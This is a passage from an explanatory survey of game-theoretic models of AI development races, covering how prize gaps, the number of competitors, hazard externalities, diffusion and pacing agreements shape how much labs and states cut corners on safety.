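| Nobody knows any capability | 38% | 0% | 38% |
| Each knows only its own | 63% | 52% | 64% |
| Everyone knows every capability | 59% | 35% | 54% |

Adding two countries exactly cancels the benefit of halving the prize gap in the first row, and nearly cancels it in the other two.

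In Polborn's model, by contrast, more competitors can make catastrophe less likely. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42% with two competitors to 32% with five and 21% with ten. The risk is highest with two competitors as long as π is at most 1, which means an *e* of 0.5 or less.

The results differ because a competitor's own recklessness affects it differently in the two models. In the 2013 model, a team's safety matters only if the team wins. With ten teams, its precautions make no difference nine times in ten, so it gives them up more readily. In Polborn's model, the competitor that takes the most risk can destroy everyone whether or not it wins. Taking more risk is as dangerous to it with ten rivals as with one, but a little extra strength is less likely to be enough to beat ten. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a disaster would come only from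 the first system to succeed or from any of several systems in use.

Gan's model, which describes companies, gives a result between the two. If the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs share it, each lab bears a smaller part of the danger it adds as more labs join, so each races harder. If each lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could have an accident.

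### When would diffusion bring in more competitors?

Diffusion could increase or reduce the number of competitors. A report on lasting leads in AGI from the research organisation RAND describes the view that AGI would be transformative but ultimately diffusive, with early leads eroding as rivals invest, imitate and move resources into the field. Diffusion makes second place worth more, but it can also make it cheaper to join the race.

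But a smaller prize gap also weakens the reason to join. A country that stays out still receives 1 − *e* if the race ends safely. If it joins, it gets a chance at the full prize, but everyone in the race takes less care. With µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the formula gives these payoffs for a country deciding whether to become the fourth competitor.

| | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
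| Stays out of a three-country race | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Joins as the fourth | 0.13 | 0.44 |

When *e* is 0.8, the fourth country joins, and so would a fifth if joining cost little enough. When *e* is 0.4, the fourth does better by staying out, even if joining is free, because it already gets most of the benefit and joining would lower everyone's safety effort from 0.83 to 0.63. More generally, once a race is dangerous enough that nobody takes full care, a country with an *e* of 0.5 or less is worse off if it joins. The four-country column in the previous table is therefore an unlikely outcome if all the countries expect the gains to spread and act accordingly.

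More competitors are likely to enter if some of them don't expect to benefit from a rival's AI. A government might fear that the leaders will refuse to sell it their AI, which would make its *e* high and give it a reason to build its own. A company that loses doesn't receive the productivity gains that its country gets from a rival's AI, so cheap imitation could draw in many firms even if every government were content to let others build the technology. The calculation also assumes that newcomers consider how their entry will change others' behavior, which they may not do.

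Emery-Xu and colleagues take the number of competitors as given. They suggest that a better model would let states stay out of the race, since most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. But those countries held back for several reasons, including the cost and the threat of retaliation, so their restraint is weak evidence of how many would join a race that anyone with enough computer chips could enter.

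### When firms split a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources, such as researchers and computers, between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, which they call fragmentation, each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed. Total speed then rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, even with no change in technology.

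Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects a net loss from AGI being achieved. As an illustration, suppose the winner gets 100, losing firms get nothing, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Each of *n* equal firms then expects 0.8 × 100/*n* − 20, which is negative when there are more than four firms.

| Number of firms | What each firm expects if it races | What it expects if it alone drops out |
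|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | −4 | −20 |
| 10 | −12 | −20 |

The critical number of firms here is four. With five, each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that drops out on its own gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe. In the actual model, the risk rises with the number of firms, so the expected value falls faster than in the table.

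Crossing the critical number changes whether a firm would welcome an agreement to stop everyone, but not how willing it is to race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's three creators work, connects this to AI executives who warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to cut safety. That behaviour is consistent in the model, but the model can't show that the executives are sincere.

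Extra resources can lower the risk only when there are fewer competitors than the critical number, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Following this recommendation requires knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which depends on the firms' payoffs and the risk of catastrophe, the quantities people disagree about most.

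More competitors are not always worse in this model. A government project that puts safety before speed adds a competitor but can lead private firms to be more cautious. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can have a similar effect, because its rivals then have less to fear from slowing down.

The contest model of Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how large that response could be. With two evenly matched countries, *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, if neither commits to more safety, each chooses a safety effort of 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60% and each expects a payoff of 0.30. If one commits to an effort of 0.6, the other's best reply is about 0.56 and the risk falls to 43%. Both are better off, with expected payoffs of 0.40 for the country that committed and 0.46 for its rival. But the first country would do better still by secretly breaking its commitment, and if the rival suspects this,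 both return to an effort of 0.4. Gan is less hopeful about the size of the response. In that model, rivals also slow down when one lab holds back, but only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model as the static 2013 race model with market structure added, so its firms can't adjust to one another over time.

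Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from the belief that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable, which the diffusion view disputes. Suppose that in the illustration each losing firm gets 60 instead of nothing, because it can adopt most of what the winner built. With five firms, each now expects 34 from the race, and with a very large number of firms, each still expects about 28. At a 20% risk, AGI is then a good bet however many firms compete. It becomes a bad bet only if fragmentation pushes the risk above about 38%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which found that firms can race into an expected loss, likewise extends its conclusions only to races with "little upside for subsequent movers".

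## How much corner-cutting remains when being first earns nothing extra?

Suppose three AI companies share a market equally, and none gains anything by beating the others. Each is worth 100, and a disaster at any one would ruin all three. A company that launches its next system early earns an extra 1.5 but raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That added risk costs each company 1 on average, so the early launcher gains 0.5 overall while its two rivals lose 1 each. If all three launch early, each earns an extra 1.5 but loses 3 on average from the added risk, leaving it 1.5 worse off than if none had launched early.

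Even with no prize for being first, each of these companies hurries because it keeps the whole benefit of its own speed while two-thirds of the harm falls on its rivals. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A country that fully accepted Ding's argument would still have this reason to hurry, because knowing that it can adopt a rival's AI doesn't make it take the rival's losses into account.

Pollution is a real-world example. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985. They attribute this to each country keeping a larger share of the benefit when it cuts sulphur. The two pollutants may also differ in how much they cost to cut, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it is.

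The externality is strongest when a competitor can't change the danger at all, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it also helps keep firms racing when there are more of them than the critical number. In Gan's model, each lab can lower the danger by slowing down, so it takes some of the harm into account.

### How fast Gan's labs go

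The model follows several AI labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all of a lab's machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. A lab can therefore cut corners only by going faster, which leaves less time for safety research.

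A lab that uses less of its computing power for capability research finishes later, but the delay is fairly small because its supply of chips doubles every six months whatever it does. A lab that puts 50% of its computing power into research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months, while one that puts in 25% takes about 22.

A powerful AI is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds a further danger because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual 5% cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

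Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of a disaster is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 0.12 means an 11% chance and an *H* of 1.39 means 75%. Delay lowers *H* by giving safety researchers time to learn, but raises it by adding months of exposure to dangerous AI. When all the labs put 50% into research, one more month of delay by all of them lowers *H* by a net amount of about 0.083, which would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster from 25% to about 27%. Gan calls this reduction in *H* the value of a month, *V*, and writes it as 8.3%. *V* shrinks as labs slow down, because they have already learned more and have less danger left to remove.

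A disaster at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times as much as a lab. If a lab is worth 1, winning is worth 4 (the lab plus the prize), losing is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, so *e* is 0.75.

The first lab to finish doesn't always win the prize. Lab *i*, which finishes after *T*ᵢ months, wins with probability

exp(−κ*T*ᵢ) / [exp(−κ*T*₁) + … + exp(−κ*T*ₙ)].

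This is a logit contest like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues used for countries, but it compares finishing dates instead of performance. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much an early finish helps. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

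### When a lab stops slowing down

Suppose three labs each put 50% of their computing power into research, and one considers finishing a month later. It would have to wait longer for its payoff, a loss Gan puts at *r* = 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Its chance of winning would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 0.05 with a prize of 3. The lab's expected stake is 2 (its own value of 1 plus a one-in-three chance of a prize of 3), so this second loss is 2.5% of its stake. Together, the two losses come to 2.75%.

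Only a third of the industry's danger comes from this lab, so its delay brings only a third of the value of a month. The delay is worthwhile if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. In general, racing labs stop slowing down where

*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's stakes, which is a half in this case. A lab will wait only if the value of a month exceeds the right-hand side.

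Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their joint payoff. If all three labs finish a month later, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the danger falls by the full benefit of a month's delay. Each lab loses only the 0.25% for waiting, so the labs keep slowing down until *V* = *r*. This threshold is one thirty-third of the one that racing labs face.

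### What the prize adds to the danger

The next table shows the outcomes for three labs. The row for *e* = 0.32 isn't in Gan's paper. It combines the hurdle from Gan's formula with the research share and risk that the paper gives for the same hurdle in another case.

| Situation | Prize, as a multiple of one lab's value | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
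| Racing, *e* = 0.9 | 9 | 12% | 95% (the most possible) | 15 months | 81% |
| Racing, *e* = 0.75 | 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, *e* = 0.5 | 1 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, *e* = 0.32 | 0.46 | 2.75% | 3% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | any | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A smaller prize makes these labs much safer, as it does the competitors in the 2013 model. When the prize shrinks from three times a lab's value to an amount equal to that value, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Without any prize for speed, the risk is 12%, compared with 6% under the common rule. The hazard externality alone accounts for the difference.

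Even the common rule leaves a 6% risk, because the labs would rather have their payoffs sooner than wait for perfect safety. The rule also serves only the labs, which don't count the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so a government that did count it would presumably want them to go slower still. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar point with a model in which firms earn profits while they develop AI. A firm with no rival keeps developing AI as long as another month of development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of a disaster in that month. With two firms, development always goes at least that far.

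The 12% also depends on how patient the labs are, since their hurdle without a prize is *N* times *r*. If three labs discounted future payoffs at 11% a year instead of 3%, as investors in a risky industry might well demand, their hurdle would be 2.75% a month and the risk would be 33%. If equally impatient labs followed a common rule, the risk would be only a little above 12%. Impatience therefore raises the risk much more when each lab counts only its own losses.

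The safe outcomes also take a long time to reach. Without a prize, labs put less than 1% of their computing power into capability research and take four and a half years to do what they could have done in 18 months. Few executives would do this, whatever they thought about prizes. If a rule for all labs could delay the finish by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve is 47%.

### Where the numbers come from

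The 75%, the 18 months and the 50% research share are all assumptions. Gan took the first two and the number of labs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group described itself as highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example". Gan then chose κ so that labs in the model would race at exactly the assumed speed. The calibration therefore can't show that real labs are racing, or how much a prize influences them.

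If the assumptions hold, a month of delay at full speed would be worth 8.3%, while impatience and the hazard externality together can explain a hurdle of only 0.75%. Labs that still refuse to wait must have another strong reason to hurry, and the only other one in the model is the prize.

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on a research share of 50%. Delay then reduces risk less, because each month spent with dangerous AI is riskier. Delay helps only if safety research teaches people something. Otherwise, a month's delay would add danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

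### Why the order of removal matters

How much of the danger we attribute to the prize and how much to the externality depends on which we remove first, because the externality multiplies the prize's effect. For three labs, the racing hurdle is three times 2.75%. The 2.75% is 0.25% for impatience plus 2.5% for the prize, and the factor of three comes from the externality.

| | Early finishers more likely to win the prize | Prize doesn't depend on speed |
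|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts only its own losses | 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%, risk 75% | 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, risk 12% |
| Each lab counts everyone's losses from its own danger | 2.75%, risk 33% | 0.25%, risk 6% |

If we remove the prize first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. That drop is 63 points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If we first make each lab count everyone's losses, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then cuts only 27 more points, or 39% of the gap. Gan reports both percentages and their average, 65%.

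The order matters for the diffusion view. Ding's argument is about the prize and doesn't give competitors a reason to take each other's losses into account, so the relevant comparison leaves that externality in place. On these assumptions, most of the danger would disappear if being first earned nothing. If governments had already agreed to hold each competitor responsible for the harm it does to others, wide diffusion would reduce the danger by much less.

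### If AI is less dangerous than that

Many people think a 75% risk is far too high. Gan also refits the model to a 25% risk, a figure that a group of forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Removing the prize first now closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the prize's share falls to 44%, so the externality is the larger cause by that measure.

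The risk that remains without a prize hardly changes, at about 10% compared with 12% when racing carries a 75% risk. If racing carries a risk of about 12%, the prize makes no difference, because labs would choose the same speed without it. At lower risks, even labs with nothing to win would put more than 50% into research. At a full-speed risk of 10%, for example, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% to them, less than the 0.75% they would need to justify waiting.

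Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because the model assumes a very fast takeoff. But if the surveys are closer to the truth, telling labs or governments that second place is fine would do little to slow them down, because they would be hurrying for a different reason: the danger seemed small and most of it fell on others.

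The same thing happens in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms earn continuing profits and there is no finish line or final prize. If the risk is low enough, two firms race for as long as they survive. But each firm's profits fall when its rival gets ahead, so the model doesn't separate the externality from the contest as cleanly as Gan's does.

### Sharing every discovery

If all the labs published everything they learned about making AI more capable as soon as they learned it, this would remove both the prize and the externality. They would all work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so no lab could improve its chance of winning by going faster.

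A shared frontier removes the externality. When each lab has its own frontier, a lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner but bears only a third of the harm. On a shared frontier, its extra research moves everyone forward by a third as much, so it also gets only a third of the benefit. Because the two fractions are equal, the lab weighs speed against danger just as the common rule does, and the risk falls to 6%.

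This result requires labs to share research, whereas the diffusion Ding describes is mostly about people using a technology. A hospital that adopts a rival country's AI makes second place more attractive, but the labs still have separate frontiers and still ignore each other's losses. Real publication also falls short of Gan's ideal, because part of the contest returns if a lab publishes a few months late, and labs may keep their best findings to themselves. The model also leaves out foreign labs, which would be able to use the published findings. That would be the main worry of any government that regards AI as a race.

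Partial measures reduce the risk much less. If one lab cuts its capability research to the share set by the common rule while the other two remain free to choose, those two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

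### When the loser can cause the disaster

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main model of a race between two countries, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a variant, the loser's tests can cause one too.

The overall chance of avoiding a disaster is then γ (gamma) times the winner's safety effort plus 1 − γ times the loser's, where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If neither country knows any capability and the better performer always wins, the safety effort of both is

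*s = µ[1 − (1 − γ)e]/(2e)*,

capped at 1. When γ is 1, this is the familiar µ/(2*e*). A lower γ makes both countries less careful. If a country wins, part of the safety of its AI now depends on its rival's precautions, so its own do less to protect its prize. If it loses, its precautions do some good, but they protect an outcome that it values less.

With µ = 1, the risks are as follows.

| Prize gap (*e*) | Only the winner matters (γ = 1) | Winner and loser matter equally (γ = 0.5) |
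|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.4 or less | 0% | 0% |

The danger still disappears when the prize gap is small enough, although *e* must now be 0.4 or less instead of 0.5. It also disappears as *e* approaches zero when each country knows only its own capability. In the countries' race, speed is useful only for winning, so a country that doesn't care about winning loses nothing by being careful. Gan's labs behave differently because going fast also brings their payoffs sooner, and they keep that benefit for themselves even when there is nothing to win.

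How much corner-cutting remains therefore depends largely on whether speed has benefits other than beating a rival. A country that expects AI to raise its productivity for decades clearly benefits from speed, because each year of delay is a year without those gains. The loss is larger if the country spreads AI widely through its economy.

The variant also changes which countries are reckless. In the 2013 model, the weakest countries take the greatest risks when each knows only its own capability. When losers can cause disasters too, a weak country has a reason to be careful even though it expects to lose. If *e* is 0.25 and the winner's precautions account for less than about 71% of overall safety, every country in the lower half of the capability range takes full care. The most dangerous countries are then the moderately strong ones, which also win more often than the weak ones. In the simulations,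 risk rises steadily as the loser's precautions matter more.

### When only the careless developer suffers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a developer that cuts corners puts only itself at risk. Two developers work towards supremacy in some area of AI over many rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays *c* for its precautions, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works *v* times as fast. The two share a gain *b* in every round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first gets a final prize *B*. A developer that is always unsafe has a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings.

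Developers tend to copy others who earn more, rather than working out their best replies. Han and colleagues ask whether a single safe developer is more likely to turn an unsafe population safe than a single unsafe developer is to turn a safe population unsafe. In a large population, the answer depends on which strategy earns more in total from one race against a safe developer and one against an unsafe developer.

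Suppose the final prize is so large that nothing else matters, and count half of it, spread over the rounds of a safe race, as 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish *v* times sooner, so they earn *v* each, if they avoid a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2*v*, while the safe one gets nothing. Adding up the two races, a safe developer earns 1 and an unsafe one (1 − *p*) × 3*v*. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if

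*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

Developers earn more if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe whenever *p* > 1 − 1/*v*, where *p* is the risk of a setback and *v* is how many times as fast unsafe developers are. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%. Unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though all the developers would earn more if they were all safe.

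If being first earns nothing extra, *B* is 0. The faster developer still gets 60% of the interim gains *b* against a safe rival, and also saves *c*. The effect of the final prize depends on its size per round relative to *b*. The next table uses the values from Han and colleagues' examples, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, in a long race. The middle rows come from putting intermediate prizes into their formulas.

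| Final prize per round | Everyone safe is better for developers if *p* is above | "Always safe" spreads if *p* is above | "Copy the rival" spreads if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| A quarter of *b* | 45% | 68% | 44% |
| Equal to *b* | 40% | 73% | 62% |
| Far more than *b* | 33% | 78% | 78% |

A developer playing "copy the rival" starts out safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. Against an unsafe rival it loses out in only one round. That loss is serious if a large prize is at stake but trivial if the gains come bit by bit, so the strategy gets much stronger as the final prize shrinks. Han and colleagues somewhat overstate its strength, because in their payoffs a developer that copies an unsafe rival bears no risk of a setback from its own unsafe rounds.

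Even without a final prize, unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk of a setback is below 25%, because skipping precautions saves money. Developers earn more by taking such small risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when safe behaviour spreads even though *p* is below 50%. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out any harm to the public.

Inspection works much better when there is no large final prize. In Han and colleagues' model, others can discover an unsafe developer in any round, and the developer then loses its interim gain for that round. If the final prize dominates, the threshold stays at 78% however likely discovery is. With no final prize and a 50% chance of discovery in each round, their formulas imply that the "always safe" strategy spreads at every level of risk. If the gains from AI come gradually through use, ordinary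 inspections and customers' reactions could remove much of the remaining corner-cutting.

The paper's supplement considers a case in which an unsafe developer's setback also destroys its safe rival's earnings. When the final prize dominates, this changes nothing, because the safe developer had almost nothing to lose. Without a final prize, safe behaviour is again harder to sustain when both developers lose than when only the unsafe one does. The threshold for "always safe" rises from 64% to 74%, and the one for "copy the rival" from 25% to 50%. The unsafe developer loses no more than before, but its safe rival now loses too, so anyone deciding whom to copy has less reason to copy the safe one.

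Adding developers increases corner-cutting when the final prize dominates the payoffs. With five developers, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others.

All of this assumes that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, with or without a dominant final prize. On a regular grid, where each developer had the same number of competitors, the results were almost the same as in the original model. The leading AI labs are few and nearly all compete with each other, so the original model probably describes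 them better. Experiments based on *To regulate or not* include *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play a similar race.

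## Does the result survive when the race unfolds over time?

Developers in Han and colleagues' model can copy their rivals only because the race has many rounds, whereas the race-to-the-precipice model has one. In several other models, competitors can wait for safety research to catch up, overtake a leader, or slow down because a rival has. A smaller prize gap still favours care in most of these models, but it often doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because a competitor's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do next.

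### Waiting until the technology is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states that decide in every period whether to deploy a risky technology or keep studying it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level by chance at the end of a period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state at level 3 can't cause a disaster, so both could avoid all risk by waiting until they reach that level, if neither feared that the other would deploy first.

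Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1. Adding 1 to each payoff puts them on the scale of the 2013 model, so *e* has the same meaning as before.

Suppose both states are at level 2 and neither plans to deploy until one reaches level 3. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − *e*/2. Now suppose one of them considers deploying the weaker version at once. The attempt has an 11.5% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise fails harmlessly. When it ends the race, the state wins 92% of the time. The state therefore gains by trying only if 0.92 is more than 1 − *e*/2, that is, if *e* is above 0.16. At lower values, both states wait until the technology is safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.

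Above that level the states deploy early, and Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity never makes the race safer. Increasing most of the other quantities in their model can either raise or lower the risk.

The effect of the distance between the two states depends on their enmity. If enmity is moderate, the laggard doesn't deploy until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology already works fairly well, the laggard gambles by deploying a version at the limit of its knowledge. Closing the gap lowers the risk in this case, because the laggard can then compete with a version it understands better. In such a race, other countries could improve safety by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away, though Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better. A capable laggard also has little reason to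 gamble if wide diffusion makes second place acceptable.

### When safer technology tempts states to deploy it

Making the most powerful version safer can increase the total risk, because states may start to use a version they would otherwise not have used. In an example with *e* = 0.3, where one state is a level ahead, both states deploy their most powerful versions if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Safety research that reduced that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race riskier.

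At *e* = 0.6, the states keep using their most powerful versions at higher levels of danger, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. A smaller prize gap thus lowers the risk but makes a partial safety improvement more likely to backfire. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough even though large risks remain.

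These results describe the safest equilibrium, but the same conditions can also allow a more dangerous one. In the draft's calculations, the two equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then refrains only if it expects the other to do the same.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also persuade a laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, names its proposal after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. In the model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge through research, and at some unknown point a discovery produces transformative AI. The state that gets there first gains from then on, and the other loses. Research also occasionally causes failures that harm both states.

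The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes. The gap between them stays the same, so the laggard could still rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and only one state's experiments can go wrong.

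In one example, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4, and the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share.

Stafford and Trager then reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 5 to 2. The laggard now accepts the deal at any distance, but the leader always refuses it because losing is no longer bad enough to make sharing worthwhile. Both states race and cause, on average, twice as many failures per period as one state would. Here a smaller value of winning makes the outcome more dangerous, the opposite of the 2013 result.

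The reversal depends on the model's assumption that sharing a discovery halves its value to the leader. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, and the leader keeps all of this while nobody else has the discovery but only half once the laggard has it too. Halving may be right for profits from selling AI abroad, but on Ding's account most of the gains come from using AI at home, and a country's factories don't become less productive when a rival's factories adopt the same methods. If the leader kept its full 0.9 after sharing, it would lose nothing from the deal and have no reason to refuse, even when the stakes were low.

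Paying the laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the laggard stops and receives only money, it falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Eventually it is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it reaches that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's decision will stop paying even earlier, so the two never reach an agreement.

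Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, several of them capable of building one within years, objected to giving up the option for nothing. The final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. The evidence on whether this trade prevented proliferation is mixed. Research cited in the draft found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, but countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

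### Slowing down together

In that model, the laggard stops while the leader continues. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for all the leading firms to slow down so that safety research could keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms would both slow down without a government forcing them.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pause) to 1 (race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two firms that start level can race forever, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold and running no risk.

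A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If only one advances, its profits grow at α, so β is the extra growth it gets from advancing alone. This premium for getting ahead is the closest thing in the model to a prize gap.

When α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 1 if the firms race together and 0.5 if they pace together. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth but subtracts the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race, and pacing can't last. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it also loses its lead. It gives up half of α, which is 1, so it slows down alone only if the hazard is above 1.

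So if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. If the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, the paper uses a kind of average that it calls the effective hazard.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing. At a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's value per unit of present profit is 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so an expectation of either pacing or racing is self-fulfilling.

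The next table shows what happens as the premium for getting ahead shrinks. Growth from advancing together, α − β, stays at 1.

| Premium for getting ahead (β) | Hazard 0.4 | Hazard 0.6 | Hazard 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.5 | Racing | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 0.1 | Racing | Pacing | Pacing |

A smaller premium never makes racing easier to sustain in this table, so the direction of the 2013 result survives. But the size of the premium matters much more than it did there. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms might still race for ever after the premium falls from 1 to just above 0.2, whereas a fall that large would make every competitor more careful in a one-shot race with a single equilibrium. A firm that learned the premium had halved would still need to guess what its rival would do. At a hazard of 0.4, the premium doesn't matter, because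 the growth from advancing together is worth the risk to both firms.

A firm can also hide its progress, since it may train a new model months before releasing it. If rivals see a capability only after a fixed lag, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace gets a head start of that length. For a hazard of 0.6, halving the premium more than doubles the longest lag at which pacing can last. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. A smaller premium and better information therefore both help pacing last.

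### Can each firm see the other stop?

Fudenberg and Koh look at this question of information more closely in *Racing to Ruin*. Their two firms advance at a fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Developing more powerful technology is dangerous but using what they already have isn't, so the danger ends when both have stopped. As in the pacing model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

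In one example, the market grows at a proportional rate of 0.3 per unit of progress, and a parameter γ sets how strongly a lead in technology increases a firm's market share. When the firms are level, a small further step raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, and each firm wants to continue until the hazard reaches 0.3 + γ/2.

| How much a lead adds to market share (γ) | Hazard at which both stop | Chance of disaster by then |
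|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 78% |

At γ = 0, the firms split the market evenly regardless of their technology, yet they still accept a 22% risk because they value growth that highly. When competition is stronger, they stop much later.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past this point in any equilibrium. A firm can stop there without worrying that its rival will continue, because the rival, once alone in the race, no longer has to fear being overtaken and prefers to stop as well.

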